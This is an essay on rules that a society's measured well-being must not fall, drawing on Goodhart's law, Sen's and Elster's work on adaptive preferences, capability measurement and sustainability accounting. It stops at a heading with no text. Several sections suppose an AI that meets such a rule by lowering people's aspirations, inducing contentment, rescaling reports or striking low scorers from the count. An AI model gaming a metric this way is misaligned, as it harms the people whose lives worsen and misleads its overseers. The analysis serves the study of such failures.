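# How a rule that society's well-being must not fall can be met by changing the people instead of protecting them

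## A rule that measured well-being must not fall, and the ways to meet it

A welfare floor is a rule that forbids any action after which a society's measured well-being is lower than at a reference date. Measured well-being is usually an average of people's answers to a question about their own lives. A legislature could impose such a rule on a ministry, or a lender on the projects it finances. The most interesting case is an AI system with enough reach to rearrange an economy. Under the rule, it may pursue whatever goal its owners gave it, and build or close anything, as long as the average does not drop below today's level. But people's answers depend on what they are like as well as on how their lives are going, so anyone able to change the people can keep the average steady while their lives get worse.

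People who could never agree on the best society can often agree that things should not get worse, which is all the rule requires. The rule also spares its author from having to list everything of value for a machine to maximise. Prohibitions can also be a safeguard against a machine whose idea of the good would lead to terrible results. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers beings that would turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. A system that simply sought the most well-being would have reason to favour them over humans. Its designers could train it to believe, falsely, that humans are worth more, but a false belief like that leads to others. The system might conclude that human DNA is what matters, and replace people with creatures that have the DNA but feel nothing. A flat prohibition needs no false belief but, as the paper grants, it must cover every action its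 author wanted to prohibit. A rule that well-being must not fall has difficulty doing this.

Critics of such rules more often complain that they lack ambition. *Positive Alignment* (2026) uses the phrase "floor without ceiling" for safety rules that define what an AI must not do without describing excellence, and points out that a model can satisfy them all and still do subtle harm over long use. Critics who make this complaint assume that the rules at least secure the minimum they set.

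A welfare floor would be easy to set up, since statisticians already collect the data. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, measured life satisfaction in nationally representative surveys, most of them every year, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe (2011) came near to the idea of a floor in *Measuring Subjective Well-being for Public Policy*, a paper for Britain's statistical office. They wrote that monitoring well-being could help ensure that other changes in society do not reduce it overall, much as governments watch GDP and look into sudden drops. Monitoring only warns of a fall, whereas a welfare floor would forbid one, so whoever is bound by the floor would have a reason to keep the data from showing a fall.

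### What the number stands for

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. They disagree about what it consists in, and Dolan and colleagues pair the three main accounts with different measures. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count, so the natural measure is a record of feelings. Researchers prompt people at random moments to report their feelings, or ask them to write a diary of the previous day's episodes and recall what they felt in each. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Economists mostly use this account, and they measure well-being by income, since more income satisfies more wants, or by what people would pay for a benefit. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, usually including health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their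 account is measured with statistics on literacy, schooling and health. Dolan and colleagues cite a comparison by Peasgood, who applied all three accounts to the same British individuals and found that the results differed dramatically for parents and for people with long commutes.

Life satisfaction, the measure a well-being floor would most likely use, doesn't fit neatly into any of the accounts. Dolan and colleagues class it as an evaluation, because respondents assess their life as a whole. Respondents make that assessment by their own standards. The Gallup World Poll, for instance, has people place their current life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible, to 10, the best possible.

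### Five ways to hold up an average

Write measured well-being as

W = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where N is the number of people the survey counts and each s is one person's score. A short chain lies behind every score. A person has conditions c: housing, health, work, safety, company. The same person has an aspiration level a, the standard against which they judge whether their life is going well. Conditions and aspirations together yield a feeling about life, and the person reports the feeling as a number. How well the life goes in the person's own experience is latent well-being, and the rule has no access to it except through the report.

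An AI can keep measured well-being from falling by intervening at any link in the chain. The rule's author meant it to act on c, so that if it damaged people's conditions in one place, it would repair them or make up for the damage. Lowering a also works, because people are then less disappointed by the same conditions. People do some of this on their own, and a preference that has shrunk or shifted to fit what is available to the person is called an adaptive preference. A third method acts on the feeling without changing conditions or standards, for example through a drug or flattery. This produces induced contentment, which is satisfaction without any improvement in what it responds to. Reported scores can also change, either under pressure from someone who wants a good figure or through rescaling, in which a score comes to mean something different to the person giving it while the feeling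 stays much the same. Finally, N can change. The average rises when low scorers leave the count or high scorers join it, even though nobody's life has changed, and statisticians call this a composition effect.

Some invented numbers make the routes easier to compare. Suppose people report accurately, and that

score = 5 + c − a.

With c = 7 and a = 5, everyone scores 7, and the floor is 7. If the AI builds a reservoir that floods the better houses, c and the score both drop to 5, which breaches the rule. If the AI then lowers a to 3, the score is 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 and the project complies, even though the houses are still flooded.

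| | Conditions | Aspiration level | Feeling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservoir | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| After the reservoir | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Conditions restored | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Aspirations lowered | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Contentment induced (feeling raised by 2) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Rescaling (people report a feeling of 5 as 7) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The composition effect requires people whose scores differ. If the reservoir floods only 20 people out of 100, those 20 score 5 and the other 80 still score 7, so the average is (80 × 7 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 6.6. The AI could bring the average back to 7 by removing the 20 from the register, or by keeping them and adding 20 newcomers who score 9, since (660 + 180) / 120 = 7. Even if the AI meets the rule by improving conditions, no particular person is guaranteed to benefit. It could leave the 20 flooded and raise c by half a point for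 each of the other 80, which would also bring the average to 7.

The evasions are wrong for different reasons. Rescaling and striking people off leave the flooded people feeling as bad as before, so any account of well-being will condemn both methods. Lowered aspirations and induced contentment are harder to condemn, because the feeling does return to 7. A strict hedonist has to say that nothing has been lost, while an objective-list theorist can object simply because conditions fell from 7 to 5. A desire theorist has to decide whether an engineered desire counts. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, one that a person endorses on reflection and remains able to revise. The complaint about the reservoir has to rest on something like this distinction, because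 people are not giving false answers.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry that a measure becomes unreliable once someone uses it to guide policy is best known from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career as an economist, Goodhart (1997) describes how he came to it at the Bank of England. In 1970 he estimated how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used this result as one argument for scrapping direct limits on bank lending, since if the demand for money was predictable, the Bank could control the amount of money through interest rates alone. The limits ended in 1971. Banks were then free to compete, and they raised the rates they paid on deposits until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. The broad measure of money grew far faster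 than the equation predicted, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Critics blamed loose policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries, and he noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

He turned this into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity was real, not a spurious correlation, but depended on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good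 measure". Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may not intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. This is relevant to any well-being floor that an official is responsible for.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from examples in schools and police forces. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), first presented in 1974, he proposed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test were found to be teaching the answers.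 In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote had far more safeguards. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes determined who got jobs and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. Life-satisfaction surveys have so far been closer to the census, but a welfare floor would make them more like the vote, because decisions would depend on them. Campbell expected that surveys used to judge local government services would attract campaigns to get respondents to answer in a particular way, and something comparable to ballot-box stuffing.

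*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that relying on a proxy can go wrong. In its basic set-up, a regulator who cannot act on the true goal sets a floor, permitting only those states of the world in which some proxy reaches a threshold. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world out of the range in which anyone observed the relationship between proxy and goal, as when the wind blows harder than the instrument can register. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks that relationship; a crude example is a teacher altering the grades. In the adversarial variant,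 another agent with its own goals breaks it.

An AI under a welfare floor is an adversarial case of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed, or that had stayed constant when the regulator first studied the system. Aspiration levels fit that description well. While they drift slowly and nobody steers them, well-being scores follow people's conditions closely enough to be used as a measure of them. Once somebody changes aspirations to move the score, it stops being a reliable guide to the goal it was meant to measure.

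How much harm follows depends partly on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes the simplest model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error, and shows that Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the law becomes strong, meaning that among the top values of the proxy, a higher proxy goes with a lower goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal. Both papers concern optimising a proxy hard. Here a floor has an advantage over a target to maximise, because an AI gains nothing under a floor by raising the score from 7 to 9.

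### What happens when the floor binds

The AI picks the plan that best serves its own goal among those that keep W at or above W₀, the level at the reference date. If the plan it would choose without the rule leaves W above W₀, the constraint is slack and the rule doesn't change what the AI does. But slack tends not to last. If a society has climbed from 7 to 8 since the reference date, the AI will take back that point whenever doing so serves its goal at all. Raising the floor every year to the latest level would remove the slack, but it would also give the AI a reason to avoid large improvements that it must later match. Soviet factory managers had the same reason to hold back ("a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%"), because beating a target by a lot raised the next one.

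When the constraint does bind, the AI has to give something up, and it will give up as little as it can. Say the reservoir adds 100 units to its goal and lowers people's score by two points. Restoring a point takes 30 units through better housing, but only 2 through lowering expectations by changing what schools and broadcasters lead people to hope for. The AI's net gain is 100 − 60 = 40 units with housing and 100 − 4 = 96 with lower expectations. It would choose lower expectations without any ill will towards the people it has flooded or any particular liking for low expectations, because both plans satisfy the rule and this one leaves 56 more units for everything else. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal debate, predicts that capable AI in general will find solutions that follow the letter of a narrow instruction exceptionally well but oppose wider human values.

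The cheap method also changes which projects go ahead. If housing were the only remedy, the floor would stop any project that did this much damage and was worth less than 60. When expectations can be lowered at 2 a point, it stops only those worth less than 4. So the floor protects people's conditions only against projects worth less than the cost of the cheapest way to meet it, however firmly the rule is enforced. If each further cut in expectations costs more than the last, the AI will mix the two methods, and people will get a little housing. An AI told to maximise the score would use the same shortcuts without being forced to, and would push them much further. But it might at least turn to housing when the shortcuts ran out, whereas an AI under a floor stops once the score reaches 7.

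English hospitals in the 2000s worked under a target of roughly this form, a limit on waiting times in emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises Bevan and Hood's findings on how hospitals responded. Some cancelled scheduled operations and moved the staff to the emergency room, which was a real improvement there but took staff from work the target did not cover. Some made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69 per cent said they were. Gaming may not explain all of this large gap, because people misremember waits.

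Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a slate of metrics, which is harder to game than a single one, together with qualitative accounts and a say for the people affected. In the reservoir example, a second floor, on conditions, would stop the AI from meeting the rule through lowered aspirations. But somebody would then have to decide which conditions to include and how much weight to give each, and much of the welfare floor's appeal was that it avoided those decisions.

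### When the AI can reshape the people it is measured by

The English figures diverged because the patients were outside the hospitals' control. A hospital could redefine a bed, but it could not change how long its patients thought four hours was. An AI that acts on a whole society may be able to influence everyone in it. Surveys, complaints and votes all depend on what people feel entitled to expect, so if aspirations fall, all three will show less dissatisfaction at the same time. A set of metrics that would expose a hospital's manipulation may then show no problem. There is also no unaffected group within the society to use for comparison.

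*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* attributes the problem to the optimising system's ability to take part in forming people's preferences. It describes an AI delegate that acts on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing the person's capacity to revise it. An objective creates an influence incentive when the best way to score well on it includes changing people. A welfare floor creates this incentive as soon as it limits the system's choices and people's aspirations are easier to change than their conditions.

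One proposed fix is to limit how an AI may meet the rule. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that nobody can observe a person's true well-being directly, so an AI has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language. The AI's own actions can shape the preferences and beliefs behind that evidence. The paper would therefore let the AI pursue its best estimate only within limits, including limits on how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs and on setting their short-term wants against their longer-term values. In the reservoir example, a cap of one point on any shift in aspirations would leave the score at 6 and the breach visible.

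A cap of that kind limits what the AI does to people, so it would not stop an AI from flooding the houses and then waiting. The rule forbids actions after which the score is lower, but it does not specify how long after. People who lose something often lower their aspirations without anyone's help, and if they have done so by the next survey, the AI has complied without any further effort.

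## Poor health that went unreported: adaptive preferences in Bengal in 1944

In 1943 famine struck Bengal, then a province of British India. Officials estimated that 1.5 million people died, and the economist Amartya Sen puts the toll at about 3 million (Sen (1987), in *Africa and India*). The following year a public health institute in Calcutta surveyed health in Singur, a rural area near the city. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reported the results, and *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) calls the survey India's first public health survey. It is now best known for Sen's comparison of widowers and widows. By Sen's account, nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, but only about one widow in forty did. No widow chose "indifferent", the answer that depends most on what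 a person thinks good health should feel like.

Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthy. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) cites studies from India and Bangladesh in which women and girls fared worse than men and boys in nutrition, medical care, illness and death. Women tend to outlive men where both get similar care, yet India had only 93 women for every 100 men. At Africa's average ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. Widows are unlikely to have escaped this pattern a year after a famine. But a national pattern is indirect evidence about particular widows in one place, and the most direct test would be for doctors to examine the people who answered the question.

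The two groups also differed in ways that had nothing to do with adaptation. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, points out that Indian husbands are on average six years older than their wives, and that widowers remarry more often than widows. A survey therefore counts as widowers only the men who have not remarried, and sick men may be over-represented among them. Relatives may also have answered for some of the widows, as they often do in Indian health surveys, which would make a figure of exactly zero less surprising.

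Sen himself showed that another survey from the same famine was badly misleading. An investigator asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and their answers suggested that the famine had killed far more men than women. But relief officials were reluctant to feed able-bodied men, so he questioned disproportionately many women. Because a woman usually has a husband, she usually has more male than female immediate relatives, and is more likely to have a dead male relative to report. More complete data showed about the same balance of male and female deaths as in normal years.

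The gap at Singur, nearly twenty to one, is probably too large for age and remarriage to explain. It is still unclear whether the widows felt well, felt ill but considered that normal, or saw no point in complaining. A welfare floor would treat these cases alike because it depends only on what people report.

### The fox and the grapes

The standard name for the first possibility, adaptive preferences, comes from the philosopher Jon Elster. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people fit their wants to what they can get. If only wants count, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he can't have them. Economists usually ask only whether people choose consistently,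 given their preferences and options, and the fox does well by that standard. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes how Elster goes beyond this "thin" theory of rationality to a broad one, in which the preferences themselves must also be rational.

Elster objects to only some of the preferences that fit a person's circumstances. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to want less, which he calls character planning. He contrasts this with adaptation, which happens without the person being aware of it. The results can look alike, but he thinks some signs distinguish them. People who plan their character tend to find more value in what they have, whereas the fox in the fable of the sour grapes belittles what he lacks. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people come to despise things they could simply have done without.

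Learning differs from adaptation in another way, because it usually survives a change of options. Someone who has lived in both the town and the country, and prefers the town, will probably still prefer it after having to move away. If the preference switches with every move, it looks like adaptation. Elster turns this into a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and R₁ and R₂ the preferences a person has under each. The person's preferences fail the condition if there are two options x and y such that

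x is strictly better than y under R₁, and y is strictly better than x under R₂.

The fox fails the test because he prefers having the grapes when they are within reach and prefers not having them when they are out of reach. A preference can fade into indifference without failing, so a fox who merely stopped caring about grapes would pass. A fox who showed sensible resignation, admitting that the grapes were sweet and getting on with his day, would also pass.

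In the reservoir example, the condition shows a difference between lowering people's aspirations and changing their preferences. Once the AI has lowered aspirations to 3, people in the flooded houses score 7 again. But in their old houses, with conditions of 7, they would now score 9. They still prefer the dry house to the flooded one, and would say so if asked to choose.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, makes the underlying point about the word "utility", which economists use both for a state of mind and for a way of ranking goods. He imagines a person who ranks bundles of goods in the same order in two periods but enjoys every bundle more in the first. If X₁ and X₂ are the bundles the person actually has in each period, it is possible that

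U₁(X₂) > U₁(X₁) > U₂(X₂) > U₂(X₁).

In both periods the person ranks X₂ above X₁, so their life has improved by their own ranking, but they enjoy it less, since U₁(X₁) is greater than U₂(X₂). When aspirations fall instead, people move to something they rank lower but enjoy it just as much. A floor that compared rankings would therefore detect an AI that only lowered people's aspirations, but not one that turned them into foxes, because that would change their rankings too.

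### People who report no lack

Sen asks us to imagine a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied. He accepts that this person's happiness is valuable, but denies that it can be the only thing of value in a life, since the person is still ill and overworked. He thinks desires are an even worse guide when used to compare people, because those who have been beaten down may lack the courage to want what luckier people want without hesitation. They may still value those things, and would say so on what he calls "serious and fearless reflection".

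This adjustment is reasonable. Sen grants that people who see no prospect of change protect themselves from disappointment by taking pleasure in small mercies, but doing so can hurt them later. He treats a family as a group whose members gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests over how to divide the gains. He argues that, other things equal, someone who values her own well-being less will get a worse share. If a woman thinks mostly of her family's welfare, the others have less reason to offer her food or medical care, and she has less reason to ask. Adaptation can then cause deprivation as well as result from it. An AI trying to put a burden where it appears to do the least harm would have a similar reason to put it on people who expect little.

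In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she interviewed in India whose views of their own lives had changed. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She seems to have thought of the abuse as painful and bad, but as something that women have to put up with. She later left him, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum also describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they were much more discontented and began to demand better services.

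Vasanti never had an adaptive preference by Elster's formal condition, because she never preferred being beaten to not being beaten. Her view of what she was entitled to changed, which is closer to a change in aspiration level. The women in Andhra Pradesh fit the idea of unnoticed deprivation better, though they too may simply have lacked information about what a healthy diet or clean water would do for them.

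### Objections to the label

Several philosophers think that writers on adaptive preferences are too quick to find fault with such preferences. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that people can have good reason to pursue what they want even if they came to want it because other things were out of reach. A dancer whose injury ends her career may come to love teaching, and it would be odd to tell her that the injury makes this love count for nothing. Most careers and many marriages begin with some adjustment to what is available, so if limited options were enough to discredit the preferences they produce, very few preferences would count.

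Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that what matters is whether a preference reflects what the person really values. Some adapted preferences do, and some unadapted ones do not. His view is closer to Sen's than the title suggests, because Sen also distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. They differ over whether adaptation deserves special suspicion. For a welfare floor it probably does, for the practical reason that somebody who controls people's options can produce adaptation on a large scale.

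Serene Khader objects in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders often mistake a reasonable compromise for impaired judgment. A woman who eats last may want more food but also want to keep the peace in a household she can't afford to leave. Calling her preference adaptive implies that she could not judge her own interests, when she may have judged them accurately. Khader keeps the concept, but only for preferences that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would likely give up under better ones. Even then, she wants development workers to find out with the person what is going on before they try to change anything. Rosa Terlazzo raises the related worry that the label itself can be disrespectful, because it marks people who are already disadvantaged as poor judges of their own good.

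These are good objections to using the label "adaptive preference" to justify overruling people. An AI allowed to discount adapted preferences could dismiss almost any inconvenient wish, since almost every wish has some history of constraint. But the objections do little to defend the floor on well-being. If the Singur widows knew they were ill and kept quiet because nobody would have paid for a doctor, their silence was rational, but the survey still missed their illness.

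### How far people's reports adapt

Apart from Singur, Sen's best-known evidence of this kind of adaptation comes from comparing Indian states. His *British Medical Journal* editorial *Health* (Sen 2002) contrasts patients' "internal" views of their health with doctors' "external" observations. People in Kerala live longer and are more literate than those in any other Indian state, but they also report the most illness. In Bihar, where schools and medical care are poor, people report very little. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Sen argues that people with better education and medical care are better at recognising illness, while those without them may mistake a treatable condition for a natural state. Srinivasan and colleagues found much the same ranking of states in national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014, with Kerala well above the national average for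 reported illness and Bihar far below it.

Comparisons between individuals give him less support. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a 2009 study by Subramanian and others, who reasoned that if disadvantage stopped people from noticing illness, the least educated should report the least of it. In surveys from the 1990s and 2004, they reported more. Indians with no formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting some illness. For sickness in the previous fifteen days, their odds were 2.5 times those of people educated beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that people of lower social and economic status reported worse health in the 2014 data. But a study of Kerala in the mid-1990s found that the highest-spending households were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value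 their health differently?* also notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness, although poorer Indians die younger.

Some of this conflict may be only apparent. Good clinics could make everyone in Kerala more likely to report an illness, while within each state poor people are sicker than rich people and report more illness. Poor people's answers would then reflect only part of their disadvantage. If poor people in some district were three times as likely as rich people to be ill, but only one and a half times as likely to report it, a researcher who saw only the reports would correctly conclude that the poor were worse off but greatly underestimate by how much.

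Checking this requires medical tests. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's self-reports with diagnostic tests of the same people and found that the self-reports substantially understated how common hypertension and lung disease were. This is the comparison needed in Singur, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people can be unaware of it without having lowered their standards. Onur and Velamuri also note that people's ratings of their overall health reliably predict mortality, which would be unlikely if adaptation had made those ratings uninformative. *In general, how do you feel today?* reports another argument for taking such ratings seriously, which is that people's perceptions of their health largely determine whether they seek care.

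Evidence about life satisfaction also suggests that adaptation is incomplete. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed tens of thousands of people in Germany. They found that satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while the poverty lasted. If an AI made Germans poor, their satisfaction might therefore stay low for a long time. But people who become poor in Germany remember a better life and see others living one, which was less true of a widow in rural Bengal.

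Sen's examples of women's work suggest that such comparisons matter. He cites a study of women who made cigarettes in Allahabad. Many of them said that earning money had won them better treatment at home, and that women should have their own income. Lace makers in Narsapur sold to the world market, but they worked at home as housewives, in what everyone regarded as their spare time. They didn't see lace making as real work and were in no position to bargain for a fair wage. Women with higher expectations may also be more likely to seek paid work, so two case studies can't establish whether the work or the expectations came first.

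### Measuring what people can do and be

Long before this, the economist A. C. Pigou had proposed a national minimum standard, which he described as "an objective minimum of conditions" and not a subjective minimum of satisfaction. It included set amounts of housing, medical care, education, food and leisure, along with sanitation and safety at work. Sen thinks this is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough, because people need different amounts of things to live equally well. One poor person may have more money and eat more than another, yet be worse nourished because of a parasite and a fast metabolism, and a rule that counted food would still rank that person higher.

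Sen proposes looking instead at what people's possessions let them do and be. He calls these functionings, and they include being well nourished, being able to read, and, in an example he takes from Adam Smith, appearing in public without shame. A capability is the ability to achieve a functioning. An investigator at Singur using this approach would have asked whether a widow could get enough to eat and see a doctor when she was ill. Her contentment would still count, since Sen includes the ability to be happy among the capabilities, but it could not make up for a lack of medical care.

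Somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment, and wants governments to secure at least a threshold level of each. Sen declines to fix a list and would leave the choice to public argument in each society. People can correct a choice made that way, but deprived people may take little part in the argument or ask for little when they do. Nussbaum's list avoids that problem but gives a philosopher a great deal of influence.

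Sen describes a way to compare lives using a list of valued things without weights. This "dominance" ordering ranks one life above another if it contains more of some valued thing and no less of any other. A floor based on this ordering would forbid any action that reduced anything on the list, so an AI could not offset worse health with better transport. But many useful projects reduce something on the list, and the longer the list, the more of them the rule would block. Dominance also can't rank two lives when each contains more of a different valued thing, so Sen thinks it very unlikely to settle every comparison people want to make.

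Measuring capabilities is harder still, and *The Measurement of Capabilities* (2008) examines whether and how researchers can do it. An ability that someone never uses leaves little evidence, so the obvious method is to ask people what they are able to do. But this relies on self-reports again, and a woman who has never considered travelling alone may sincerely say that nothing prevents her, even if something would.

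This leaves room for gaming. Suppose 40 people in a village need treatment every year, and treating each costs one unit. An AI required to keep treatment available could run a clinic for all 40, at a cost of 40 units. Or it could persuade 30 of them that their pains are a normal part of getting older, and run a clinic for 10. The clinic would turn away nobody who asked for treatment, so an inspector who looked for queues would find none. To catch the AI, the inspector would have to ask a doctor, not the villagers, how many people were ill, and check whether the clinic could treat them all. Some AI researchers want systems to protect people's power to achieve a range of goals, and any measure of that power would need a similar check.

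Requiring functionings instead of capabilities would close this loophole, since the AI would have to get all 40 treated. It would also give the AI a reason to treat people who had refused. Sen distinguishes fasting from starving for this reason. Both people go hungry, but only the one who is fasting could eat. A rule about nourishment alone would require an AI to break a hunger strike. A rule about the ability to eat would allow the strike, but it would also be met if the AI had talked people out of eating. Neither measure shows which refusals are a person's own. Finding out requires looking at how the refusal came about, which was Elster's starting point.

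### A floor set after people have adapted

So far the danger has been that people will adapt to something the AI does, but at Singur, if Sen is right, the people there had adapted before anyone measured them. Suppose we set the reference level for a welfare floor by measuring a society with two villages of equal size. One has conditions of 7 and an aspiration level of 5. The other has been poor for generations, with conditions of 3 and an aspiration level of 1. By the same formula as before, everyone in both villages scores 7.

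| The poor village | Conditions | Aspiration level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the reference date | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| People learn to expect more | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Conditions improve, expectations rise faster | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| The village catches up completely | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The rule gives the AI no reason to help the poor village, since its people already score as high as their neighbours. It also penalises some measures that might help. A programme like the one in Andhra Pradesh, which taught women to expect more, would lower the village's score to 5 and the average to 6, which breaches the floor. Improving conditions by two points would still breach the floor if aspirations rose by three. Bringing the village up to its neighbour's standard would leave the score unchanged.

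A floor on self-reported health would have the same fault. Srinivasan and colleagues quote Sen's observation that regular use of medical services reduces illness and makes people more aware of the illness they have. If Bihar acquired Kerala's clinics and schools, its people would probably live longer but report more illness, which the rule would count as a decline. Elster raised the same problem about the Industrial Revolution. If it increased people's desires faster than it increased what they had, someone who counted only satisfaction would have to call it a change for the worse, even if people had previously been content only because they could imagine nothing else.

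Measuring capabilities instead of satisfaction would show that the second village was poor, but wouldn't by itself change what the rule required. If conditions must not fall below their level at the reference date, the village's floor is 3, and its children would grow up with that floor and no memory of anything better. Pigou's minimum and Nussbaum's thresholds avoid this because they don't depend on how people were living when they were first measured. Against a minimum of 5, the village is two points short, and an AI that only avoided doing harm would leave it there. The rule would have to require improvement as well as forbid decline, and the people writing it would have to agree on how much is enough.

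## Plastic trees and the rule of non-declining welfare

Environmental economists adopted a rule much like the welfare floor as a definition of sustainable development. The best-known version comes from John Pezzey's 1992 paper for the World Bank. *Sustainable Development Concepts* defines development as sustainable if the utility of a representative member of society never declines, or dU/dt ≥ 0 at every future date. This is stricter than a floor fixed at a reference date, because every gain raises the minimum. The economists who developed the rule mostly planned to check it by adding up what each generation leaves to the next, which looks much harder to manipulate than asking people how satisfied they are.

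### From welfare to wealth

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, build on theory that Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta had worked out earlier with Karl-Göran Mäler. They don't require each year's welfare to match the last. They add up the welfare of present and future generations:

V(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ U(C(s)) e^(−δ(s − t)) ds

Here C(s) is everything people consume at time s, including leisure and what nature provides. U turns consumption into welfare, and δ is the discount rate on later welfare. Development is sustained at time t if dV/dt ≥ 0. A generation can be worse off than its parents without breaking this rule if later generations gain enough.

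Nobody can observe V, because most of it lies in the future. But what people will be able to consume depends on the stocks they inherit, such as forests, oil, machines and skills. Write Kᵢ for the size of stock i, and pᵢ for its shadow price, which is how much V would rise if there were one more unit of it. Then

dV/dt = r + Σ pᵢ (dKᵢ/dt)

where r covers changes from outside the model, such as unexplained technological progress. If r is zero, a society passes when the stocks it builds up are worth at least as much as the stocks it uses up, so a rule about welfare has become a rule about wealth. For a growing population, Arrow and colleagues test wealth per person, which is correct only under assumptions that they admit are strong.

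Their figures for Venezuela between 1995 and 2000 show how much one stock can make up for another.

| Venezuela, 1995–2000 | Change in wealth per person (US dollars of 2000) |
|---|---|
| Natural capital (oil, gas, minerals, forests, land) | −19,800 |
| Rising value of oil reserves, net | +13,247 |
| Health (longer expected lives) | +13,012 |
| Education | +281 |
| Buildings, machinery and foreign assets | −708 |
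| Damage from climate change | −475 |
| Total | +5,557 |

Venezuela's natural capital per person fell by 12.1 per cent in five years, partly because the population grew by more than a tenth. Total wealth per person fell by 0.79 per cent a year without health but rose by 0.05 per cent a year with it, because longer lives made up for the lost oil and forest. Venezuela still failed the test once Arrow and colleagues allowed for falling productivity, with wealth per person falling by 2.94 per cent a year without health and 2.07 per cent with it. The health figures are rough because Arrow and colleagues had no mortality data for 1995, so they assumed that death rates had improved as much from 1995 to 2000 as they did over the next five years. They call the results on health suggestive, and supported them with further theory in a later note.

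Wealth accounts catch some declines that ordinary economic statistics miss. In the United Nations Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2018* (2018), wealth per person had fallen since 1998 in 44 of 140 countries, although income per person had risen in all but a handful. But a country can still pass a wealth test while its natural capital shrinks. According to IISD's *Comprehensive Wealth Data* (2022), a speaker at the launch of a later edition said that natural capital had fallen by 28 per cent, or by half per person, while manufactured and human capital had grown.

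### Wants without a date

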